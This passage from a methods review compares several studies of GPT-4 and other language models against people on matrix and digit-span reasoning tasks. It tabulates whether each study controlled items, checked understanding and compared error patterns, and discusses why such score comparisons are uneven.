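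| Study | Same items and information | Checked understanding of the task | New or altered items | Compared errors with people's | Compared links between tests with people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, digit matrices | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lewis and Mitchell, digit matrices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Wang and colleagues, digit span | No, models could still see the digits | No | Digits leave little to memorise | Yes | No |
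| Haznitrama and colleagues, text matrices | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues, 13 tasks | Same items in three tasks | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, for some tasks |

None of these studies meets every condition. Lewis and Mitchell come closest for matrices. Their results support the claim that people coped better than GPT-4 when the blank moved, but don't measure GPT-4's fluid reasoning on a human scale. Haznitrama and colleagues also compare performance fairly in their box test, where some people could see their earlier moves, as the models could.

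The usual comparison between models and people on forward digit span fails because the model can read the list while it answers, whereas people have to remember it. Letting people read the list too would make the test conditions more equal, but the test would then measure copying in both people and models.

Comparing abilities may require evidence beyond scores, because there are still few unrelated families of models. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change a model's training or its test questions and measure the effect directly, an advantage that psychologists lack.
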